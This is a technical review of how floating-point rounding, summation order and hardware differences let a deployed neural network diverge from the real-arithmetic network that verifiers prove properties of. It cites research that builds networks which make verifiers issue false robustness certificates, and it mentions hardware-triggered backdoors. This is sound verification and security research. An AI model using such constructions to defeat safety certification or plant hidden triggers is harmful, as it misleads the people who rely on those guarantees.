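# Floating-point, nondeterministic and quantized execution as a gap between verified and deployed neural networks

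## The network that is proved and the network that is run

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. Interest came first from engineers who wanted guarantees for networks acting as controllers, for instance in aircraft collision avoidance. It grew when machine-learning researchers found that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the label an accurate network assigns to it. Testing can find such a change but cannot show that none exists. More than a dozen programs now attempt the proof, and since 2020 their developers have compared them at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round.

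A proof must be about something exactly specified, which in neural network verification is nearly always a function on the real numbers, with no rounding. The deployed network is a computer program that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, rounds after almost every operation, and adds up long sums in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Often the network is also translated before it is verified. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that current verifiers read a copy of the network exported to a common file format, ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), and not the program that the developers trained. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that someone can therefore prove a property of one object while the deployed system executes another. The running program may then violate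 the property even if the proof is correct.

### Classifiers and robustness

Most of the evidence on this gap concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A simple classifier passes its input x through a series of layers. Layer ℓ takes the list of numbers z₍ℓ₋₁₎ from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W₍ℓ₎, adds a list of biases b₍ℓ₎, and applies an activation function φ to each entry:

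a₍ℓ₎ = W₍ℓ₎ z₍ℓ₋₁₎ + b₍ℓ₎,  z₍ℓ₎ = φ(a₍ℓ₎),  with z₍₀₎ = x.

Each entry of a₍ℓ₎ is a weighted sum, and a neuron is one such sum together with its activation. The usual activation is ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. For MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits, the input is a 28-by-28 grid of pixel brightnesses and the output is ten scores, one for each digit. ReLU never needs rounding, since its result is either its argument or zero, so all the rounding in a network like this comes from the weighted sums. A neuron that takes a whole MNIST image as input adds up 784 products.

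The property that verifiers most often try to prove is robustness. Write N(x) for the list of scores and argmax N(x) for the class with the highest one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the standard definition: the network is robust at x, for a perturbation radius ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x).

In words, every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x. Murray uses Euclidean distance, but many other papers use the largest change to any single entry. Under that measure, if pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel shift by up to a tenth of the full range at once.

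If i is the predicted class at x and j is another class, the margin at a nearby input x′ is N(x′)ᵢ − N(x′)ⱼ, the score of i minus the score of j. The network is robust at x if every margin stays positive over the whole region. Rounding can affect robustness by pushing a small positive margin to zero or below somewhere in the region, or by changing the predicted class at x itself.

Robustness is one case of a more general kind of property, in which a condition on the input implies a condition on the output. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, a network takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and issues one of five advisories. One property is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Everything below about real and rounded arithmetic applies to such properties too, though researchers have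 mostly studied the gap between the two through robustness.

### What a verifier promises

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region. It can return "true", "false" or "unknown". A result of "true" for a given input and radius is a certificate. The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

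Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a program that is complete but not sound. It searches for a misclassified input near x and answers "true" if it finds none. The program is complete because there is nothing to find when the property holds, but it is not sound because the search may have missed a misclassified input. Achieving both is harder. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

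Three families of verifier come up repeatedly in the work on floating-point execution.

**Mixed-integer programming** encodes the network as linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1, and passes them to a general-purpose solver. Weighted sums are already linear, but each ReLU neuron needs a 0–1 variable d to record whether it is on or off. If the neuron's weighted sum a always lies between −L and H, then z = max(0, a) is equivalent to the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ H·d and z ≤ a + L·(1 − d). The solver then looks for an input within ε of x for which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the number of on–off combinations doubles with each neuron that could be either on or off.

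**Bound propagation** computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Suppose two inputs each lie between 0 and 1. Their difference then lies between −1 and 1, and after a ReLU between 0 and 1. The verifier continues to the last layer and returns "true" if the lower bound on every margin is positive. Plain intervals don't track how quantities depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly lose less of this information because they propagate linear expressions instead of bare numbers. Where the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem, for example into the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off, and bound each case separately. This is called branch and bound, and it can make the method complete. α,β-CROWN, the winner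 of VNN-COMP 2026, mainly uses bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). For smaller networks it adds mixed-integer programming.

**Lipschitz certificates** replace the analysis of a region with one number. A Lipschitz constant Lⱼ for the margin against class j is a bound on how fast that margin can change as the input changes:

|mⱼ(x₁) − mⱼ(x₂)| ≤ Lⱼ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂.

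The verifier computes the margin at x and checks that mⱼ(x) > Lⱼ·ε for every competing class. With a constant Lⱼ of 2 and a radius ε of 0.3, a margin of 0.7 passes and a margin of 0.5 does not. The constant comes from the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which measure the most each matrix can stretch a vector. The check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray notes that recent work has applied it to networks with a billion parameters. The check is incomplete because a single constant must cover the most sensitive part of the input space, so it overstates the sensitivity almost everywhere else.

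### Numbers in a computer

As described so far, these methods involve no rounding. But a computer represents most non-integer numbers in floating point, as a significand times a power of two, s × 2ᵉ. The exponent e sets the number's scale, and the number of bits it has determines the format's range. The significand s holds the digits, and its length determines the format's precision. Because 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal expansion, a program rounds 0.1 when it reads it in.

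The IEEE 754 standard fixes what happens in a single operation. As Gao and Harms (2023), in *Half precision wave simulation*, summarise it, an addition or multiplication must behave as if the machine had first worked out the exact result and then rounded it to fit the format. Write fl for the computed result and ∘ for the operation. With rounding to the nearest number, which is the default,

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u.

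The bound u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. It equals 2⁻ᵖ for a significand of p bits, including any implicit leading 1. The bound does not hold for results too large for the format (overflow), or for results so close to zero that the format has no smaller exponent and must drop significant digits. In that lowest range, only the absolute error is bounded.

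Four formats matter for neural networks. Higham (2018) tabulates the values for the three shorter ones in *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*, and Gao and Harms give the unit roundoff of float64.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits (p) | Unit roundoff u | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 (double precision) | 11 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
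| float32 (single precision) | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 (half precision) | 5 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | about 65,500 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.91 × 10⁻³ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Of the two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as float32 and so covers nearly the same range, but it holds only about three significant decimal digits, compared with about four for float16.

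A relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ sounds harmless, and in one operation it nearly always is. Trouble can start when a later subtraction removes the large part of a number and leaves the error behind. Szász and colleagues use a sum of three terms to show this:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1, but float32 arithmetic gives 0. The addition should give 16,777,217, but float32 numbers just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the exact sum falls halfway between two of them. The default rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which here is 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. Float64 numbers of this size are close enough together to include 16,777,217, so the same steps give 1.

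If the order is changed to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the two large terms cancel first and the answer is 1 in both formats. Rounded addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ, although they are always equal in real arithmetic. A neuron with weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and with every input equal to 1, computes this sum. Its output depends on the number format and the order of addition, and the mathematical description of the network specifies neither.

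The effect also occurs in float64, but at larger numbers, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0. In bfloat16 it already occurs at 256, where 256 + 1 gives 256. The weights in this example are extreme, but determining how far rounding moves the output of an ordinary layer requires error bounds on long sums.

### Two networks and two verification problems

Szász and colleagues define two networks. The theoretical network is a function f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights and biases and every operation is exact. The deployed network is r(x; θ, E), where E is the execution environment. This includes the number format and rounding rule, the hardware, the libraries, the compiler, the batch size (how many inputs the machine processes together), the order of addition, and anything else that affects the arithmetic.

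The two differ even when E is fixed. The deployed network accepts only inputs that the format can represent, a finite set X instead of a continuous space. The weights may also need rounding before they can be stored. The output of r changes in small steps, whereas f is continuous. Murray applies this to Lipschitz certificates, concluding that a network executed in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

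Often E is not fixed, and the order of addition varies from one run to the next. In that case, Szász and colleagues let r(x; θ, E) be the set of all outputs with nonzero probability. They do not model how likely each output is, so a result that appears once in a billion runs counts as much as the usual one. This strict standard makes sense against an attacker who can choose or wait for the right conditions, but it may be stricter than necessary for someone who only wants a low failure rate.

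To state the verification problems compactly, they add a last layer that subtracts each score from the score of the class predicted at the original input x*, so that the network outputs its margins directly. Let D be the set of inputs within ε of x*. The theoretical problem is to prove that

for every x in D, f(x; θ) ≥ 0.

The deployed problem is to prove that

for every x in D that the format can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0.

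The theoretical and deployed properties do not imply each other. The theoretical property may fail only at points that floating-point numbers cannot represent, in which case the deployed network is safe although f is not. Rounding can also raise a slightly negative margin to exactly zero, which counts as a pass. The case where the theoretical property holds and the deployed one fails matters more for safety, and the three-term sum is an example. Suppose the sum is the whole network and the property is that its output is at least 1/2. The property is true in real arithmetic, where the output is 1. It is false in float32 with every order of addition allowed, because the output can be 0 or 1.

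Soundness therefore has two meanings. A verifier has theoretical soundness if every certificate it issues is true of the network computed in exact real arithmetic. It has practical soundness if every certificate is true of every output the network can produce in its execution environment. A certificate is false if an output of the running network violates it, even if its proof contains no mistake.

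The verifier also computes in floating point, which makes it easy to lose the distinction between the network that is proved and the network that is run. Carefully written verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this protects only theoretical soundness. Suppose that such a verifier bounds the three-term sum in float32 and adds in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. No step needs rounding, so its interval is [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not 0, which the deployed network may well produce. Had the verifier added in the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, its first step would have given an interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2 and its second the interval [0, 2], which covers both outcomes. Szász and colleagues proved more generally that in any environment that allows every order of addition, there are inputs and orders for which interval arithmetic misses an output that can occur. They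 stress that doing the verifier's own arithmetic exactly would not help, because the result would still describe f. They also built networks around sums of this kind, and every verifier they tested issued false certificates for at least some of them.

Practical soundness depends on the execution environment. A verifier can be practically sound for a network run in float32 on one processor with a fixed order of addition, but not for the same network on another machine. A claim that a network is verified is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the network will run, and it may no longer hold if the GPU or batch size changes.

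The organisers of VNN-COMP must decide when a claimed counterexample is real. Earlier editions accepted one that met the conditions to within a small tolerance. This changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. For 2026 the organisers instead ran every counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on a CPU. An input that breaks the property exactly in that run counts against any tool that claimed a proof. An input that breaks it only to within 10⁻⁴ still earns full points for the tool that found it, but doesn't count against the others. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. They write that the reference run is itself a rounded computation and need not agree with the real arithmetic that many verifiers assume, so the verdict can depend on numerical details close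 to a boundary. In the terms of Szász and colleagues, the tools mostly reason about f, but the competition settles disputes with a single sample of r.

The idea that a proof and a running program concern different things is much older than neural network verification. In *Program Verification* (*Communications of the ACM*), James Fetzer (1988) argued that algorithms, as logical structures, are proper subjects for deductive proof, while programs, as causal models of those structures, are not. He thought a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform was "not even a theoretical possibility". In a 1990 Usenet post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, he wrote that proofs still provide relative and inconclusive evidence about performance, and that testing has to go with them. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*,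 replies that this counts only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary, since all of physics consists of theorems about models and works well enough. Paulson seems right, and the dispute bears on rounding less than it might appear to. Fetzer's objection applies to any physical machine, which can overheat or break whatever anyone has proved. By contrast, the IEEE standard defines rounding mathematically, so r(x; θ, E) is as fit a subject for proof as f(x; θ), as long as someone can write down E.

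## How far rounding can move a network's output

The IEEE standard limits the error of each operation. From that limit, one can bound the error of a weighted sum, then of a layer, and finally of every score the network produces. The bound is often loose and sometimes useless, but it shows which features of a network and its execution environment make rounding dangerous.

### The error in one weighted sum

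The rule that a computed result equals the exact one times (1 + δ) needs a small correction for results very close to zero. Murray uses the standard corrected form, which holds whenever the result does not overflow:

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, where |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a.

The constant a is half the smallest positive number in the format, or 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in float32 and 2⁻²⁵ in float16. Only multiplication and division need the η term, because the format can exactly represent any sum of two of its numbers that is small enough to underflow. In float32 the term is so small that the derivation below leaves it out.

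Take a neuron's weighted sum s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and suppose that the program adds from left to right. Rounding the first product multiplies it by a factor (1 + δ). Each of the following n − 1 additions rounds the running total, which multiplies everything already in the total by another such factor. The first product therefore collects n factors, and later products collect no more than that. The computed sum is

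ŝ = w₁x₁(1 + ψ₁) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + ψₙ),

where each 1 + ψᵢ is a product of at most n factors between 1 − u and 1 + u. By a standard lemma, which Higham and Mary (2018), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, take as their starting point, such a product differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu is below 1. Adding up the errors of all the terms gives

|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

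The bound holds for any summation order, because adding n products always takes n − 1 additions and no product can pass through more than that. Some orders put each product through far fewer. If the program adds neighbouring pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each product in a sum of 3,072 terms passes through at most 12 additions.

A neuron that takes in a whole image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, computes a sum of 3,072 terms. In float32, nu is then 3,072 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00018. If the absolute products add up to 100, the sum is off by at most about 0.018. In float16, nu is 1.5 and the formula no longer applies. Murray uses (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is defined for every n, but here it comes to about 3.5. This allows an error three and a half times the sum of the absolute products. The true result can never exceed that sum, so the bound gives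 no information about a float16 network of this width.

Yet many networks run well in 16 bits. Higham and Mary explain that the worst case requires every rounding error to have the maximum size and push the total in the same direction. They treat the errors as independent random variables with mean zero, and prove that nu/(1 − nu) can then be replaced by roughly λ√n·u. This bound fails with probability at most about 2n·exp(−λ²/2), where λ is a constant chosen to set the confidence. For 3,072 terms and λ = 6, the bound holds with probability at least 99.99%, and the factor is about 0.00002 in float32 and 0.18 in float16.

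The assumption that rounding errors are random and independent is not literally true. Higham and Mary point out that some operations, such as adding small integers, have no rounding error, and that an error can depend on earlier ones. Their bound describes what usually happens, which is not enough for a verifier that must cover every input, because an attacker can search for an input on which the errors add up instead of cancelling.

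### Accumulating in a wider format

Software often keeps weights and activations in a low-precision format but adds up their products in a higher-precision one. According to El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference guided by componentwise forward error analysis*, this is because accumulating in low precision risks overflow and a large build-up of rounding error, and most specialised matrix hardware can accumulate in high precision with little or no loss of speed.

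Adding the products of float16 numbers in a float32 running total gives a useful error bound, which pure float16 arithmetic did not. The product of two 11-bit significands has at most 22 bits, so float32, with 24, holds it exactly. The additions then round with u = 2⁻²⁴ instead of 2⁻¹¹, and the program rounds to float16 only once, at the end. For 3,072 terms, the error is at most about 0.00018 times the sum of the absolute products, plus about 0.0005 times the result itself. This bound is nearly as good as float32's, apart from the final rounding to float16, which recurs at every layer.

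The error depends mostly on the format of the running total, which the description of a model often omits, so it is not enough to know that a network "runs in float16". El Arar and colleagues compared two accumulation formats on networks with weights stored in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format with a unit roundoff of 1/16. The networks had three, five or eight layers and classified either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size. On 10,000 test images, accumulating in float16 was more accurate than accumulating in FP8 in every case. For a sum of 784 terms in FP8, nu is 49, far beyond the range where the worst-case bound applies.

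### From one layer to the next

A layer receives numbers that already contain errors. It multiplies those errors by its weights and adds new ones of its own. Murray turns this into a recursion. Let D₍ℓ₎ be a bound on the Euclidean length of the list of errors after layer ℓ. The input itself has no error if the format can represent it, so D₍₀₎ = 0, and

D₍ℓ₎ = α₍ℓ₎ D₍ℓ₋₁₎ + β₍ℓ₎.

In float32, the factor α₍ℓ₎ is only slightly larger than the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU cannot enlarge an error, because it never moves two numbers further apart. The term β₍ℓ₎ covers the layer's own rounding and is roughly nu times the length of the incoming vector, times the spectral norm of the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The signs are removed because rounding error grows with the size of the individual products, even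 when they largely cancel.

Written out for three layers, the bound is

D₍₃₎ = β₍₃₎ + α₍₃₎β₍₂₎ + α₍₃₎α₍₂₎β₍₁₎.

If every layer can double an error and adds 0.00001 of its own, the total grows from 0.00001 after the first layer to 0.00003 after the second and 0.00007 after the third. After ten layers it would be about 0.01. Errors from the first layer count most because every later layer can magnify them. This calculation assumes that each layer magnifies the error as much as it can, but real errors are seldom magnified that much at every layer.

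Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* that the output a network computes in floating point is exactly what it would produce in real arithmetic with slightly different weights. For a ReLU network, the relative change in each weight is at most nu/(1 − nu), where n is the number of inputs to that weight's layer. The altered weights depend on the input, so a verifier cannot check a single altered network in place of the deployed one.

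Beuzeville and colleagues add a further term to their result when computing the activation function introduces rounding error of its own. This term is large where the function is nearly flat, as the S-shaped function tanh is for large inputs. They conclude that activation functions may need higher precision than the weighted sums.

### When the predicted class can change

An error matters for classification only if it changes which score is highest. Suppose that rounding moves each score by at most e. The worst case for the predicted class is that its own score falls by e while a competitor's rises by e, so

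computed margin ≥ real margin − 2e.

The predicted class can change only where the real margin is at most 2e. With e = 0.00001, rounding cannot change the class of an input with a margin of 0.7, or of nearly all ordinary images. A certificate covers a whole region, however, so its safety depends on the smallest margin in that region. A complete verifier certifies both a region whose smallest real margin is 0.000001 and one whose smallest is 0.7, but only the second certificate is safe from rounding errors of this size.

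Bounding the error of each score separately gives a somewhat looser bound than necessary, because errors from earlier layers affect both scores and partly cancel in the margin. Murray therefore bounds the error of the margin directly. The last layer's own rounding errors must still be counted in full, since the program computes and rounds the two scores independently.

### Cancellation

The bound on a weighted sum is proportional to the sum of the absolute products, which can be much larger than the result. The ratio between them,

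κ = (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|) / |w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ|,

is the condition number of the sum. Multiplying it by nu/(1 − nu) gives a bound on the relative error. When all the products have the same sign, κ is 1. In the earlier example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ it is about 34 million, which is enough to turn a unit roundoff of 6 × 10⁻⁸ into a possible error larger than the result.

Murray produced the same effect in a trained MNIST network by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer's biases to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the additions and subtractions cancel, except that ReLU now lets through some values it would have set to zero. In float32, numbers just below one million are 1/16 apart, so adding the bias rounds away much of the detail in the hidden layer. The output layer then sums huge products, which introduces errors in proportion to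 their size, and the final subtraction removes the huge part but leaves the errors. The gap between the real-arithmetic and computed outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude, yet accuracy on the test set fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so ordinary testing would hardly reveal the change.

In ordinary networks the condition number varies widely from neuron to neuron. El Arar and colleagues found that the variation comes mostly from the denominator, meaning the sums with large relative errors are mainly those that land near zero. To save computation, their method first computes every sum in FP8, estimates from the results which sums are badly conditioned, and recomputes only those in float16. On ReLU networks it recomputed less than a quarter of the sums, and with a strict enough threshold it was as accurate as computing every sum in float16. Depending on the network, between 77% and 90%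 of the sums were negative, so ReLU set them to zero, removing their errors. On tanh networks, recomputing about 30% of the sums reduced the estimated computation by 20% compared with using float16 for every sum, but was not quite as accurate.

These averages over test images are good evidence that low precision rarely harms a typical prediction, but weak evidence of its effect on the worst input in a certified region.

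### Why the output jumps

Rounding breaks Lipschitz bounds because a tiny change in the input can change which representable value a result rounds to. For example, computing (x + 1) − 1 in float32 gives 0 when x = 2⁻²⁴, because x + 1 lies exactly halfway between 1 and the next float32 number, and the tie rule rounds it down to 1. For the next float32 value of x, the sum rounds up and the result is 2⁻²³. The inputs differ by 2⁻⁴⁷ and the outputs by 2⁻²³, so the slope is nearly 17 million, compared with 1 in real arithmetic.

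Since a format holds only finitely many inputs, some enormous constant does exist on paper, but a certificate that used it would cover almost no perturbation. The useful replacement is a limit with a fixed allowance. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic margin m, and rounding moves the margin by at most E, then the computed margin m̂ satisfies

|m̂(x₁) − m̂(x₂)| ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + 2E.

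However close the two inputs are, the 2E remains. Verifiers that account for floating-point execution, discussed later, rely on allowances of this kind.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, measured how rounding error affects the scores of trained image classifiers. They took an image that a verifier had certified, changed a single pixel by at most 10⁻⁶, and recorded the largest change in any score. The scores fluctuated irregularly as the pixel value changed. No neuron switched between on and off, so the scores would have changed linearly in real arithmetic, and the fluctuation came from accumulated rounding error.

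### Details outside the simple model

**Overflow.** All the bounds above assume that no result, including any partial sum, is too large for the format. The largest float16 number is about 65,500, so 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 gives infinity when added from left to right, whereas 60,000 − 60,000 + 60,000 gives 60,000. Murray's sufficient condition for avoiding overflow is that the sum of the absolute products, enlarged to allow for rounding and for the bias, stays below the largest number in the format. One has to check this layer by layer together with the error recursion, because earlier errors affect the size of each layer's computed input.

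**Flushing to zero.** Some software saves time by replacing subnormal numbers, those too close to zero to keep all their significant digits, with zero. Murray tested single additions and multiplications in the machine-learning library TensorFlow and found that it flushes subnormals in float32 and float64, with no supported way to turn this off. In float32, flushing raises the possible absolute error per operation from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶, about 10⁻³⁸, and introduces this error into additions too. The error is negligible unless later weights are extremely large. In float16, flushing would raise the possible error to 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006 per operation, which is not negligible over thousands of operations, but TensorFlow's float16 arithmetic followed the standard.

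**Fused multiply-add.** Many processors can compute w·x + c in a single instruction that rounds once, instead of separate multiply and add instructions that each round. With w = x = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), separate float32 instructions give 0, while the fused one gives the exact answer, 2⁻²⁴. The bound on a weighted sum still holds, because fusing only removes roundings. But a proof based on rounding after every operation no longer describes the calculation the processor performs.

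**Fast convolution.** A convolutional layer slides a small filter of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Winograd's method shares work between neighbouring positions. For a filter (g₀, g₁, g₂) and four inputs (d₀, d₁, d₂, d₃), it produces two neighbouring outputs with four multiplications instead of six. It computes the first output as

(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

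In real arithmetic this equals d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. The calculation also introduces products that are not in this sum, such as d₂g₀, and relies on them cancelling. If d₂g₀ is large, the rounding error can exceed the bound for the direct sum in any order. Jia and Rinard describe the Winograd routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library as faster than the alternatives they tested but with higher numerical error. They expect that verifiers that account for rounding in direct sums could be extended to Winograd's method, though nobody had studied how well that would work.

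### Measured errors and worst-case bounds

One can measure the rounding error at one input by running the same float32 weights in float64 and comparing the outputs. For a sum of 3,072 terms, nu in float64 is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so the float64 run is close enough to exact for most purposes.

Beuzeville and colleagues did this with two networks they trained on Fashion-MNIST to about 90% accuracy. They evaluated ten test images at each stage of training and compared the errors with several bounds. In a layer with 500 inputs, leaving aside the activation's own error, the worst-case bound on the change to each weight is about 500u. The bound for random rounding errors is about √500·u, or 22u. A third bound, which also assumes that the weights are random with mean zero, is only about 2.5u and does not grow with the width of the layer. The measured errors followed the general behaviour of the second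 bound but were clearly smaller, and they were much closer to the third.

The result was the opposite for a single layer with random weights and inputs that were all positive, where the bound proportional to √n matched the errors almost exactly. The very small errors of trained networks therefore depend partly on weights of mixed sign, and someone who chooses the weights need not mix their signs. The comparison is also weak because it uses λ = 1, for which the theorem does not guarantee that the bound holds with any positive probability, so the close agreement is an observation about these networks and not a consequence of the theorem.

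The size of the output error depends on how sensitive the network is to weight changes, as well as on how large those changes are. In the convolutional network, the weight changes needed to account for the rounding were about ten times smaller than in the fully connected one, but the output errors were similar in size. Beuzeville and colleagues infer that the convolutional network was about ten times more sensitive to such changes.

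Worst-case rounding bounds can be large even in float32. Murray compared two networks with the same hidden layers, one trained on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, and the other on CIFAR-10. The allowance for rounding was on average 0.08 times the allowance for the input perturbation on EMNIST and 1.09 times on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have much larger norms (29.2 against 10.6), which increased the rounding allowance, and Murray certified them for a smaller radius, which reduced the perturbation allowance. In float64, the rounding allowance did not change the verdict for any test input on any of the networks.

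## Why the same network gives different outputs on different machines and in different batches

The worst-case bound on a weighted sum holds for every summation order, but a real system uses only some of those orders. Which ones it uses depends on details that are not in any description of the network. When a program calls a library to multiply matrices, the library selects a kernel, a routine that carries out one operation on a processor. Libraries often contain many kernels for the same operation, which would give the same result in real arithmetic but group the additions differently.

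Two machines may give different outputs for the same input, even if each repeats its own results exactly. A single machine may also give different outputs when it repeats a computation, and its output for one input may depend on which other inputs are in the same batch. These variations have different causes, and a remedy for one often does not fix the others.

### How processors divide up a sum

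Adding thousands of products one after another would leave most of a modern processor idle, so kernels add in parallel. CPUs have SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight float32 numbers, so a kernel can keep eight running totals and combine them at the end. With 512-bit instructions, it can keep sixteen. A kernel can also divide the terms among CPU cores. GPUs have many more processing units, and a kernel may split one long sum among several of them. In matrix multiplication, programmers call this split-K, because K usually denotes the length of the sum.

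Each way of splitting up the terms adds them in a different order. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ is exactly 2, but a single running total in float32 gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding when added to 2²⁴. If one unit adds the first two terms and another adds the last two, only the first 1 is lost and the combined result is 1.

In bfloat16, the order of addition can change the result even with much more ordinary numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078, the next bfloat16 number after 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then changes nothing. In float32, both orders give the same answer.

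The units must also combine their partial sums. A kernel can store the partial sums and add them in a fixed order, which makes the result repeatable, or each unit can use an atomic addition to add its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. With atomic additions, the hardware guarantees that every partial sum is added, but not the order, which can change from run to run.

### Differences between machines

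Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on 75 computer configurations, 64 using CPUs and 11 using GPUs. Even with the same TensorFlow version, trained model and input, these configurations produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities.

Each CPU always repeated its own results. Nine generations of dual-core Intel and AMD processors gave five distinct outputs, which matched differences in the SIMD instructions the processors supported. The number of cores also mattered, because with more cores, each gets a smaller share of the work, which eventually becomes too small for the widest SIMD instructions. At 16 cores, all the Intel generations except the two oldest gave the same output. Moving a network to a machine with more cores of the same processor generation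 can therefore change its outputs.

On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. Before the first prediction, the software timed the available algorithms for each layer and kept the fastest. Some compute the weighted sums as a matrix multiplication. Others, such as Winograd's method, perform different arithmetic and round differently. Schlögl and colleagues traced a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, which used the same algorithm for the first 15 convolutions and diverged only in the last three, where the GTX 1650 switched to Winograd's method.

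On a set of CPU machines, one model gave nine distinct outputs in float32, four in float64 and three in float16. Float16 numbers are much farther apart than float32 or float64 numbers, so rounding often removes small differences, but the differences that remain are larger. The machines that agreed with each other in float16 followed no clear pattern.

These differences rarely changed the label of a natural image. In slides accompanying the paper, Schlögl and colleagues show an input that two Intel processors label "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348 and an AMD processor labels "shirt" with confidence 0.98742346. They also searched for an input close to the decision boundary and found one that the Intel processors labeled "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011 and the AMD processor labeled "coat" with confidence 0.49999996.

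*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) gives a simple example of two GPUs disagreeing. A program uses matrix multiplication to sum the squared entries of a 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01. The exact value is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905, which are one and sixteen float32 steps below 1. The results differ because the library selects different kernels for the two GPUs. The float32 number nearest to 0.01 is slightly too small, so the squares of the stored entries add up to about 0.999999955. The A100 returns the float32 number closest to that sum, so its result is as accurate as float32 allows.

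Möller and colleagues conclude that a trained model is a family of slightly different functions, one for each kind of hardware. Results can differ even on the same chip. Some models gave different results on a virtualised partition of an A100 than on the whole A100, while others matched bit for bit. A later section describes their main subject, networks built to exploit such differences.

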